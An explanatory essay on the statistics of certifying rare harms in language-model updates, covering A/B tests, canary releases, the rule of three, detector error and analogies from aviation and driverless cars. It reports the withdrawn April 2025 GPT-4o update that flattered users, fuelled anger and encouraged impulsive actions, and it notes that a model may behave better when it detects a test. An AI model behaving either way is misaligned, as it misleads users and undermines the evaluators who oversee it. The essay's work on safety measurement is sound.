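# Why online experiments cannot certify rare harmful behaviors before a model is promoted

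## How a model update reaches users, and what certifying it would mean

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, and the company that operates the chatbot changes the model several times a year. A new version is a *candidate model* until the company decides to give it to all or most users, a decision called *promotion*. Companies often try the candidate on live users first. When they randomly assign those users to the old or the new model and compare the results, they are running an *online experiment*, or A/B test. The method comes from the web industry, where it is routine. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) reports that LinkedIn was running over 5,000 experiments a year. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* that it had agreed to buy Statsig, an experimentation company whose platform it was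 already using.

Online experiments are good at detecting small changes in common user behavior, such as clicking a button or returning the next day. Harmful behavior by a language model can be much rarer. If a model reinforces a user's delusion once in a million conversations, a trial on a small share of users may contain one such conversation or none, and its results will look about the same as they would for a harmless model.

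### The route of one update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an OpenAI model update reached users in the spring of 2025. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. By then the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

OpenAI starts with a base model, which has already learned to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. In post-training, it first trains this model to imitate good answers, some written by people and some by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, reward signals score the answer, and training shifts the model toward answers that score well. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules for model behavior, and whether users like the answer. Teams test many small changes to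 this process one at a time and then combine them, so the version that goes to review can contain a new combination of changes that were each tested separately.

OpenAI first reviews a candidate model without live users. It runs offline evaluations on prepared prompts in mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and uses the scores as a proxy for usefulness. Experienced employees also talk with the model to judge how it feels in use, in sessions they call "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a launch. In 2025 they dealt mostly with malicious users seeking harmful help, but they also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI measured hallucination (the confident invention of facts) and deception too, but it used the results more to track progress than to block releases, a practice it promised to change. It used red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the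 company try to provoke bad behavior, for the most advanced models and risky new products, so a routine update could presumably go out without it.

OpenAI tested candidate models on live users last, after they had passed safety checks and looked like improvements. It ran an A/B test with a small number of users and looked at aggregate measures: thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. None of these is a count of harmful replies. After testing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI began the rollout on a Thursday, finished it on Friday, and spent the next two days watching early usage and feedback. Once it decided to return everyone to the previous version, doing so took about another 24 hours.

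The release process has gained steps since then. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a further check, in which the candidate answers recent real conversations in place of the old model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) puts a stage of internal deployment between research and public release. OpenAI also delayed one candidate, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 over concerns raised by its own researchers, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

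Anthropic, which makes Claude, follows a similar sequence. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* lists benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, followed by deployment to small groups of users before the rest. Behavior can also change while the model stays the same. In April 2026 Anthropic instructed the model in Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep its answers short. It did this by adding a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. The change passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one measure. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that Anthropic then removed the line and added waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less intelligent. For counting harms, an "update" therefore has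 to include changes to prompts and settings as well as new models.

### Canary releases and A/B tests

Engineers call the first small exposure a *canary release*. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines this as putting a change live on only part of a service, for a limited time, and using the results to decide whether to continue. No test environment matches real traffic exactly, so some defects will get past any tests, and a canary limits the damage they do. In Google's example, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests. If it handles 5% of the traffic, it causes failures on only 1% of all requests, and engineers can see the fault at once by comparing the two versions separately.

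Google regards canarying as effectively a form of A/B testing. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, advises against combining the two. A canary release should finish in minutes or hours because it is meant to catch breakage, whereas an A/B test may need days to distinguish a difference between two versions from chance. The two methods use nearly the same machinery but differ in the size of effect they can be expected to detect.

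LinkedIn built this difference into its releases. Xu and colleagues divide a rollout into phases. The first sends the new version to a few percent of users and serves only to limit damage. The second splits users half and half for at least a week, because an even split gives the most precise comparison. A short phase at, say, 75% may follow if engineers worry about server load. After promotion, the company may keep a small *holdback group*, for example 5% of users, on the old version for a month or more so that it can still compare the two versions and see whether the measured effects last. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes this process as a sequence of A/B tests in which the share on the new version changes until the company launches it fully or drops it.

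Xu and colleagues argue that the small phase is for limiting risk and that decisions should be based on the even split. They criticize teams that stay at 5% waiting for a statistically significant result. OpenAI's 2025 account describes a test on "a small number" of users followed by a rollout to everybody within two days, which looks more like LinkedIn's first phase than its second. The total number of users can also overstate how much evidence a test provides. At LinkedIn, 60% of experiments affected less than a tenth of active users, so most drew evidence from far fewer people than the site's millions of visitors. Similarly, a chatbot trial with a million conversations contains very few about suicide, and only those can show how the candidate handles the subject.

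### Harm events and base rates

A *harm event* is one occurrence of a defined harmful behavior, and its *base rate* is how often it occurs per unit of use. The unit may be a message, a conversation or a user-week (one person's use over one week). A conversation or user-week with one or more harmful replies counts once. The choice of unit can change the base rate a great deal.

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot in one week. Each has five conversations of ten replies, which makes 50,000 replies. Ten of those replies are harmful.

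| Unit | Ten harmful replies, each to a different user | All ten in a single conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Per message | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Per conversation | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Per user-week | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

The per-message rate is the same in both columns, although ten people encountered the harm in one case and a single person encountered it ten times in the other.

Published figures show the same spread. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of the users active in a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as did 0.01% of messages. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the two figures were 0.15% and 0.03%. These figures measure distress or attachment among users, and the rates of bad replies would be lower unless the model answered every such message badly. If the average user sent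 21 messages a week, the figures would also imply some clustering, with each user in the psychosis or mania group accounting for about three flagged messages on average.

In August 2025, an error at Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server, which made the answers worse. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, but Anthropic reported that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. On Google's cloud platform, the same error affected fewer than four requests in a million. Comparing such rates requires knowing the unit, period and population for each.

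It also needs a definition that different people apply in the same way. Even clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies in mental-health conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Automated detection also makes errors. OpenAI compares it to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The measured count of a rare harm can therefore depend as much on the detector as on the model.

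### Finding, comparing and certifying

People who say that they have "tested" a candidate for some harm may have done any of three things.

Testers may have tried to *find* the behavior by producing at least one example. Red-teaming does this well, since a skilled attacker goes straight to the situations where failure is likely. One example proves that the behavior exists but doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary use, because the attacker's prompts are very different from ordinary traffic. Difficult evaluations have the same limitation. On more than 1,000 challenging mental-health conversations, OpenAI's automated graders found an updated GPT-5 compliant with the desired behavior 92% of the time. The remaining 8% does not estimate the failure rate among ordinary users, as OpenAI itself warns. An unsuccessful search is even weaker evidence about rates, since its result depends on where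 people looked.

They may have *compared* the candidate with the old model to see whether it is worse, as an A/B test does. Because assignment is random, the model is the likely cause if the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. But the result is only relative to the old model. If the old model did harm at an unacceptable rate, a candidate that matches it does too. A candidate can also be measurably worse than the old model and still be well within any sensible limit.

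To *certify* a model is to show, at a stated confidence, that the rate of a harm is below a stated limit, such as one in 100,000 conversations. This requires a limit fixed beforehand and a large enough sample that resembles real use. OpenAI made a related distinction when it evaluated its replay method. It checked separately whether the method had predicted if a behavior would become more or less common and whether it had predicted the actual rate, and it treated the rate as the higher standard. Predicting the direction is enough to compare two models, but certifying one requires an estimate of the rate with a realistic margin of error.

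### False alarms, power and confidence

Three statistical ideas determine how useful any of these tests is, which an example about olives can illustrate. A shop sells pitted olives that sometimes still contain a stone, and it is considering a new supplier. It opens 100 olives from each supplier and will reject the new supplier if its olives contain at least three more stones than the current supplier's.

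Suppose both suppliers leave one stone in every hundred olives. In about 4% of trials, the new supplier's olives will still have at least three more stones than the old supplier's, just by chance. This is the *false-alarm rate*, the chance of an alarm when nothing is wrong. Now suppose the new supplier leaves two stones in every hundred. The shop's rule catches this only about 18% of the time. This is the test's *power* against a doubling, where power means the chance of detecting a difference of a given size when it exists. So if there is no alarm, the shop has learned very little about whether the new olives are worse. It could reject on a gap of one stone instead, which would catch more bad suppliers but turn away more good ones. To improve on both, it has to open more olives. Google describes the same tradeoff with canaries, where strict criteria reject good releases and loose ones let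 bad releases pass.

A *confidence bound* concerns a single supplier. If the shop opens 100 of its olives and finds no stones, it cannot conclude that there are none in the warehouse. It can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three olives in a hundred have stones, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain no stones only about 5% of the time. If the shop had promised its customers no more than one in a thousand, this sample would be far too small to certify the promise.

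AI companies are in the same position as the shop, but with far more customers. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (*Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек*, 2026). At that scale, a harm that affects one user in a million each week affects 1,200 people a week. Some harms are common enough to measure in an experiment before promotion. The question is how rare a harm must be before such an experiment can no longer measure it, and what can be used instead: replayed conversations, statistical extrapolation, or surveillance after release. Drug regulators built that kind of surveillance because their trials were also too small to reveal rare side effects. The question covers only harms that people can define and count across many users. It excludes dangers such as real help with a biological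 weapon, where a single event would be too many and one example found in testing is reason enough to stop the promotion.

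## What the arithmetic of rare events allows any test to show

### What a clean record proves

The shop in the olive example opened 100 olives, found no stone, and could rule out only rates above about three in a hundred. The same reasoning works for any sample size. Suppose a harm occurs with probability p in each conversation, and conversations are independent of one another. One conversation is free of the harm with probability 1 − p, so all n of them are free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

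(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet had a serious complication with a procedure. After 300 operations without a death, a surgeon can claim with 95% confidence only that the risk of death is below 1%.

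A company therefore needs 300,000 conversations with no cases to certify that a harm is rarer than 1 in 100,000 conversations. If one case occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the company needs about 470,000 conversations. With two cases, it needs 630,000.

A model that only just meets the limit will almost always fail this test. A model whose true rate is half the limit will cause an average of 1.5 harms in 300,000 conversations, and will cause none only 22% of the time. Even at a tenth of the limit, a model will fail about one time in four. The minimum sample is therefore enough only for a model much safer than the limit requires.

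The rule gives an upper bound, and it is a mistake to use it as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when several such bounds are combined. Suppose a company looks for ten kinds of harm in 300,000 conversations and finds none. The rule gives each kind an upper bound of 1 in 100,000, and these add up to 1 in 10,000. But applying the rule once to all ten kinds together gives a bound of 1 in 100,000, because none of the conversations contained any of them.

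### Comparing the candidate with the old model

An A/B test needs a larger sample because both counts vary by chance. If each model handles n conversations, and the harm occurs at rate p0 under the old model and p1 under the candidate, the candidate's count will exceed the old model's by n(p1 − p0) on average. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of √(n(p0 + p1)).

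The test has to meet two demands. Chance alone should rarely set off the alarm, so the threshold lies z_a standard deviations above zero, where z_a is 1.96 for the usual two-sided 5% level. A real increase should usually set it off, so the average difference must lie another z_b standard deviations above the threshold, where z_b is 0.84 for 80% power. Setting n(p1 − p0) equal to (z_a + z_b) standard deviations and solving for n gives

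n = (z_a + z_b)² × (p0 + p1) / (p1 − p0)²

The first factor is about 7.85. If the rate of harm doubles, p1 is 2p0, so the rest of the formula reduces to 3/p0 and each model needs about 23.5/p0 conversations.

| Harm rate | Clean conversations needed to certify a lower rate | Conversations per model needed to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 235,000 |
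| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.35 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 23.5 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 235 million |

Smaller increases take far more conversations to detect. Detecting a tenfold rise takes a little over 1/p0 conversations per model, a 50% rise about 78/p0, and a 10% rise about 1,650/p0.

In every row of the last column, the old model produces about 24 harms during the test and the candidate about 47. The base rate cancels out because 23.5/p0 conversations, each with an extra risk of p0, produce 23.5 extra harms, whether the harm occurs in one conversation in a thousand or one in ten million. If the harm is rarer, the company must enroll more users or run the test longer, but the candidate still harms the same number of extra people before the test can be expected to detect the rise, because a live test can detect a rise only by letting it happen.

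A very large control group somewhat reduces the number of extra harms needed to detect an increase. If 1% of users get the candidate and 99% stay on the old model, the company knows the old rate almost exactly, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small group using the candidate. Detecting a doubling then takes 10 to 13 extra harms, depending on the exact form of the test. Enlarging the control group further gains almost nothing. Waymo, the robotaxi company, explains this on its safety page with a class of 20 pupils, 10 of whom fail an exam that 30% of pupils in the district fail. The class does not differ significantly from the district. Comparing it with 100,000 pupils across the state instead of 1,000 in the district makes almost no difference, because the class still has only 20 pupils.

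### A two-week trial on a million users

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, and its operator gives a candidate model to 1% of them for two weeks. The experiment then collects 2 million user-weeks of data on the candidate. Under the old model, a certain harm occurs in one user-week in a million. The candidate doubles that rate, which would mean 100 additional harms every week after promotion.

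The arm would produce an average of two harms at the old rate and four at the new one. The bell-curve approximation behind the sample-size formula is poor for counts this small, so this calculation uses Poisson probabilities. The calculation assumes that the company knows the old rate exactly, tests only for an increase, tolerates a 5% false-alarm rate, and looks once, at the end. At the old rate, five or more harms would occur 5.3% of the time, just over the allowance, so the threshold for an alarm has to be six. At the doubled rate, six or more harms would occur 21% of the time, so the trial would miss the doubling in nearly four cases out of five. In about one case in four, the worse model would produce two harms or fewer, which is no more than the old model's average.

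The trial also cannot certify much. If it records exactly two harms, the number expected at the old rate, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3.1 per million, so the company cannot rule out a tripling. The trial does have about 80% power to detect a rise to four per million.

The company would have to run the 1% arm for 10 to 13 weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of harm. OpenAI updated GPT-4o roughly every ten weeks, and at that pace the next candidate would be ready by the time the test finished. A 10% arm would need only about a week, but it would expose ten million people to the candidate, and they would suffer the same 10 to 13 extra harms as in the longer test.

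### Detectors that make mistakes

All these figures assume that someone notices every harm and never raises a false alarm. A company cannot have people read millions of conversations, so it uses an automated classifier, which misses some harms and raises some false alarms.

Suppose a harm occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and a classifier catches 90% of cases but also flags 1 harmless conversation in 10,000. In a million conversations, the classifier catches nine of the ten harms and adds 100 false flags, for a total of 109 flags. If the candidate model doubles the rate of harm, the total rises to 118. With these two rates, the formula gives a sample of about 22 million conversations per model, compared with 2.35 million for a perfect detector. Almost all of the increase comes from the false flags, since the missed harms alone would raise the sample only to about 2.6 million.

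The number of extra harms is no longer constant either. While the candidate handles its 22 million conversations, the doubling causes about 220 extra harms instead of 24. For a harm ten times rarer, a test with the same classifier would need nearly 2 billion conversations per model, and the candidate would cause about 2,000 extra harms during the test. Once false flags greatly outnumber real cases, making the harm ten times rarer multiplies the required sample by almost a hundred.

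People could check the flags to reduce the sample needed. With perfect reviewers, the test would again need 2.6 million conversations per model, which would produce only about 600 flags to read. But real reviewers disagree, as OpenAI's clinicians did, and would count some false flags and throw out some real cases.

Drug-safety researchers call this problem misclassification. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, explain that errors affecting both groups equally usually bias a comparison toward "no difference", which can hide a real harm. Errors that affect one group more than the other can bias the result in either direction. This second kind seems a serious risk with language models, because a new model often has a new style. In the example above, if the candidate's wording led the classifier to raise 109 false flags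 per million conversations instead of 100, the result would look the same as a doubling of the harm.

### Harms that come in clusters

The formulas also assume that conversations are independent. Harmful replies concentrated among a few users provide much less information than the same number spread across many users.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of observations in a cluster, such as conversations per user, and ρ measures how alike the observations in a cluster are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical results. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety tests. With ten observations per cluster and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so a company needs nearly twice the sample that independent observations would require. With 25 per cluster, it is 3.4.

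If a harm is rare and every affected user suffers it three times, the test still needs about 24 extra affected users, who together suffer about 70 extra harms. Counting users instead of replies removes most of the problem of repeated harms to the same user. This is one reason the running example uses user-weeks, though the same person can still appear in both weeks.

Published results do not always allow this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and one of the four prompts went wrong in about half of its samples. Readers can use the report to estimate the share of prompts that can go wrong, but not the share of responses that would be bad for users.

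### How far a clean result should move belief

Confidence bounds show which rates a result rules out. Kaur uses the *likelihood ratio* to measure how much the result should change someone's mind. This is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

Suppose an unsafe model does harm on 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000. The unsafe model is 0.77 times as likely as the acceptable one to get through 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, without doing harm. If the two possibilities seemed equally likely before the test, a perfect score lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only from 50% to 44%.

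More prompts would help, but Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most that is feasible. When an unsafe model is again compared with one that is half as harmful, a clean run of that size can at least halve the odds that a model is unsafe only if the unsafe rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, no set of prompts within that budget is enough, however varied the prompts are. The harm in the running example is well below this threshold, so a clean run on 100,000 prompts would lower the odds of a doubled rate by only about a tenth. Stricter standards raise the threshold. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers a wrong release a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay would need 9,204 clean prompts if the unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

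Kaur uses the same arithmetic against people who dismiss benchmarks altogether. If an unsafe model would cause harm on 1 in 100 prompts, a clean run on 520 prompts cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nearly 14. Kaur calculates that such a run is stronger evidence than a single observed harm whenever the unsafe rate is above about 1.3 in 1,000. The comparison is a little odd at higher rates, because an unsafe model with a rate of 1 in 100 should produce about five harms in 520 prompts, so seeing just one also suggests that the model is acceptable. A single harm suggests the model is unsafe only if the unsafe rate is below about 2.7 in 1,000. Kaur's main point still holds, that a clean run is strong evidence when an unsafe model would cause harm often.

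Adaptive red-teaming, in which each attempt builds on the model's last reply, can also get around the need for a large sample. Suppose an adaptive campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. At an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, a passive benchmark, which waits for the harm to turn up, would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same. These percentages are Kaur's illustration, not measurements. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns would provide less evidence of safety than that single one. The strength of the evidence depends on how well the campaign separates unsafe models from acceptable ones, which a high success rate alone does not show.

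Self-driving cars offer a real example of a test that separates safe systems from unsafe ones well. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, put an open-source driving system through designed tests in simulation and on a track. The system showed only 6 of 14 required skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate. These results were enough to reject it without millions of miles of driving on public roads.

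Testers can treat a failed campaign as evidence that a flaw is absent only if they know how often their method finds the flaw in a model that has it. To measure this, they need a practice model with the flaw. Kaur finds that laboratories often build one but almost never report the success rate. If the candidate behaves better when it detects a test, the success rate on the practice model will overstate how well the method works on the candidate.

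More importantly for promotion decisions, this approach works when the safe and unsafe models differ in kind. In the running example, both models sometimes do the harm, and one does it twice as often, so a skilled attacker would probably succeed against both. To detect the doubling, testers would have to concentrate on conversations where the harm is likely. If it occurs in 1 in 100 of those, 2,350 conversations per model are enough, but only if the test conversations resemble the dangerous real ones.

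### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced the same limit decades before language models. Civil airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test software that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. The first failure would take about ten billion hours on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running day and night, and one failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

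Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around this. The first is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

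The second is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But independence is an assumption, and checking it at such low rates takes as long as testing the whole system. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a reason: some inputs are hard for everyone. The same objection applies when an AI company puts a safety filter behind its model and multiplies the two failure rates, because a strange conversation that misleads the model may well mislead the filter too.

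Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after about 20 years and found their basic message still valid. They rejected other writers' claim that they had set a fixed numerical ceiling. Cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but it had also shifted the doubt to whether the test setup and the program that marks the answers could be trusted. The same qualification applies to Kaur's limit of 100,000 prompts. A company could generate ten million, but it would then depend on how realistic they were and how well its classifier graded them.

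The public could judge self-driving cars against a familiar benchmark, the US road death rate, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that they were no worse, a result that follows from the rule of three. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing a 20% improvement with 80% power would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet.

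*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such calculations rely on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This inaccuracy matters a great deal for a trial with two or four events, but not much here, because 11 billion miles at the improved rate would include about 99 deaths. Kalra and Paddock were optimistic in treating the human rate as exactly known.

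Since then, companies have accumulated the miles by carrying passengers. Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026 and counted 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. It had about 3 such crashes where 50 would be normal, a difference far too large to be chance. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the independent IIHS, also found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. The total reached 271 million miles by September, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026), and only then came close to the distance Kalra and Paddock require for testing the death rate. That distance would suffice only if nobody had died.

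Waymo's figures for single cities show how easily a record with no crashes can mislead. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes because its cars had none in 5.4 million miles. Human drivers would have had 1.2 on average over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 29% chance of having none.

### Whether prior knowledge can fill the gap

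A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) criticizes Kalra and Paddock on the grounds that nobody tests a car, or a model, in complete ignorance. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to their existing confidence.

Littlewood and Strigini worked through that question in 1993 with Bayesian statistics, which combines a belief held before a test with the test's result. They began with an observer who has no useful prior knowledge. After seeing a system run for some time without failure, this observer should give it only even odds of running that long again without failure. In the running example, a clean trial of 2 million user-weeks would justify only even odds of another clean 2 million, which the full user base accumulates in less than three and a half hours.

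They then asked how confident an observer would have to be before the test. Suppose a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and testers can watch it for only a thousand. In one of their examples, an observer must start by giving the system a 46% chance to reach 50% after a thousand flawless hours, so the test adds only four percentage points.

Suppose a company estimates from earlier updates that its candidate model has a 10% chance of having doubled the harm and a 90% chance of having left it unchanged. Two harms in the two-week trial would lower the chance of doubling to about 6%, and four would raise it to about 19%. Neither result would settle the matter, and the company's decision would rest mostly on its initial 10% estimate.

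It is still better to state your real prior beliefs openly, so that others can dispute them, than to pretend to know nothing. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that supposedly neutral priors give conflicting results when a test has found no events. After n trials with no events, two standard choices give 95% upper bounds on the event rate of about 3/n and 1.9/n.

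But the prior then needs its own evidence. A company might cite a record of ten harmless updates in a row. A formula that Littlewood and Strigini use then gives an 11-in-12 chance that the next update will also be harmless, assuming that all the updates are alike and that nothing else is known. That leaves a 1-in-12 chance of a harmful update, so the record provides only modest assurance. The estimate also assumes that the company would have noticed rare harms in the first ten.

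A developer might also argue that the candidate differs only slightly from a model with a long safe history. Engineers build trust in bridges and engines this way, one small change at a time. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this works for complex software, because nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and a small change can have large effects. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 combined changes that had looked beneficial individually.

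Littlewood and Strigini proposed instead designing the surrounding system so that its safety doesn't depend on such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let engineers assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms to make up the difference. For self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock similarly recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in from the road.

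## What randomized online experiments show about model updates

A randomized experiment is the most reliable way to collect evidence from real use. It assigns users to the candidate model or the current one at random, so the two groups are alike on average in every trait, including those nobody has measured. A news event or a school holiday affects both groups equally. A before-and-after comparison is much weaker, because users and their questions change from week to week.

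A live experiment also evaluates the model on users' actual requests, which test writers have to guess.

Detecting a doubling of a harm that occurs in one user-week in a million takes about 23.5 million user-weeks per model. A one-week trial on ChatGPT, which has 1.2 billion weekly users, would need about 2% of those users in each group. If the harm were ten times rarer, the trial would need about 20% in each group. Low statistical power is therefore partly a choice for a company of this size, because it can run a bigger trial if it is willing to expose more people and can recognize the harm when it happens.

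### Getting more out of each user

A *guardrail metric* is a measure that a change must not worsen, even if the change improves the measure it was designed for. A shop that tests a new checkout page to raise sales might use page speed and refund requests as guardrails. An AI company could use an automated count of harmful replies. With guardrails, a company can check for harms that its main metric ignores, but they do not add statistical power. Using many guardrails also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent guardrails, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless candidate has a 64% chance of setting off at least one.

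In *variance reduction*, analysts subtract the part of each user's behavior that they could have predicted from past behavior, then compare what remains. Someone who sent 200 messages last week will probably send many this week, whichever model answers them. If the correlation between past and present behavior is ρ, the variance falls by a fraction ρ². A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of users needed.

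For a rare harm, this barely reduces the variance, because the correlation is roughly the chance that a user who suffered the harm in the earlier period suffers it again during the trial. If that chance is 10%, the variance falls by 1%. Better knowledge of who is at risk hardly helps either. Suppose a company could identify in advance the 0.1% of users who account for every case of a one-in-a-million harm. Only one in a thousand of them would suffer it in a given week, and since nobody could predict which ones, the variance would fall by just 0.1%.

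Analysts can also leave out users whom the change could not have affected. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, note that companies do this more as their experimentation programs grow, because it gives a stronger signal for small populations. If a change affects only 1% of users, including everyone else makes its average effect 100 times smaller. Leaving them out can make the experiment about 100 times smaller.

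Analyzing only the relevant conversations doesn't reduce the total number needed to detect a change in a rare harm. Suppose a harm occurs only in conversations about suicide, which make up 1% of the total, and its overall rate is 1 in 100,000. Its rate in conversations about suicide is then 1 in 1,000, so detecting a doubling takes 23,500 of them per model. To collect that many, the company needs 2.35 million conversations for each model, about as many as it would need if it analyzed all of them.

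The restriction does help with detection. The imperfect classifier in the previous section raised 100 false flags per million conversations. If the company ran it only on the relevant 1%, it would raise about one, assuming it made mistakes at the same rate there. The reduction would probably be smaller, because a conversation about suicide is harder to judge than one about cooking. Analysts also have to select conversations by something the candidate cannot influence, such as the user's first message. If they selected by the whole conversation and the candidate led more people to talk about suicide, they would be comparing different kinds of people.

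A fault in Claude Code in the spring of 2026 shows where this kind of analysis could be useful. Anthropic had changed the program to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept clearing it at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change passed code reviews, automated tests and employees' own use of the product, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. Since the change affected only sessions that had been idle, a comparison limited to those sessions would have been much more sensitive than an average over all sessions.

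### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update had passed every formal step in the company's review, including the live test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update, then ran A/B tests with some users on the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. The clear winner was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

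Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH seemed off. It flattered users and was too eager to keep conversations going. Three employees recalled that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some testers felt that the behavior was "slightly" off, others were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked the testers to look for sycophancy.

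OpenAI's release process did not measure sycophancy. Its written rules for model behavior already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems, but their work was not yet part of the process. Such a measure was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had to weigh good test scores against the unease of some testers, and it launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it.

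OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and users complained almost immediately. One jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it endorsing harmful statements. OpenAI monitored the model for two days and concluded on Sunday that the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage and began a full rollback on Monday.

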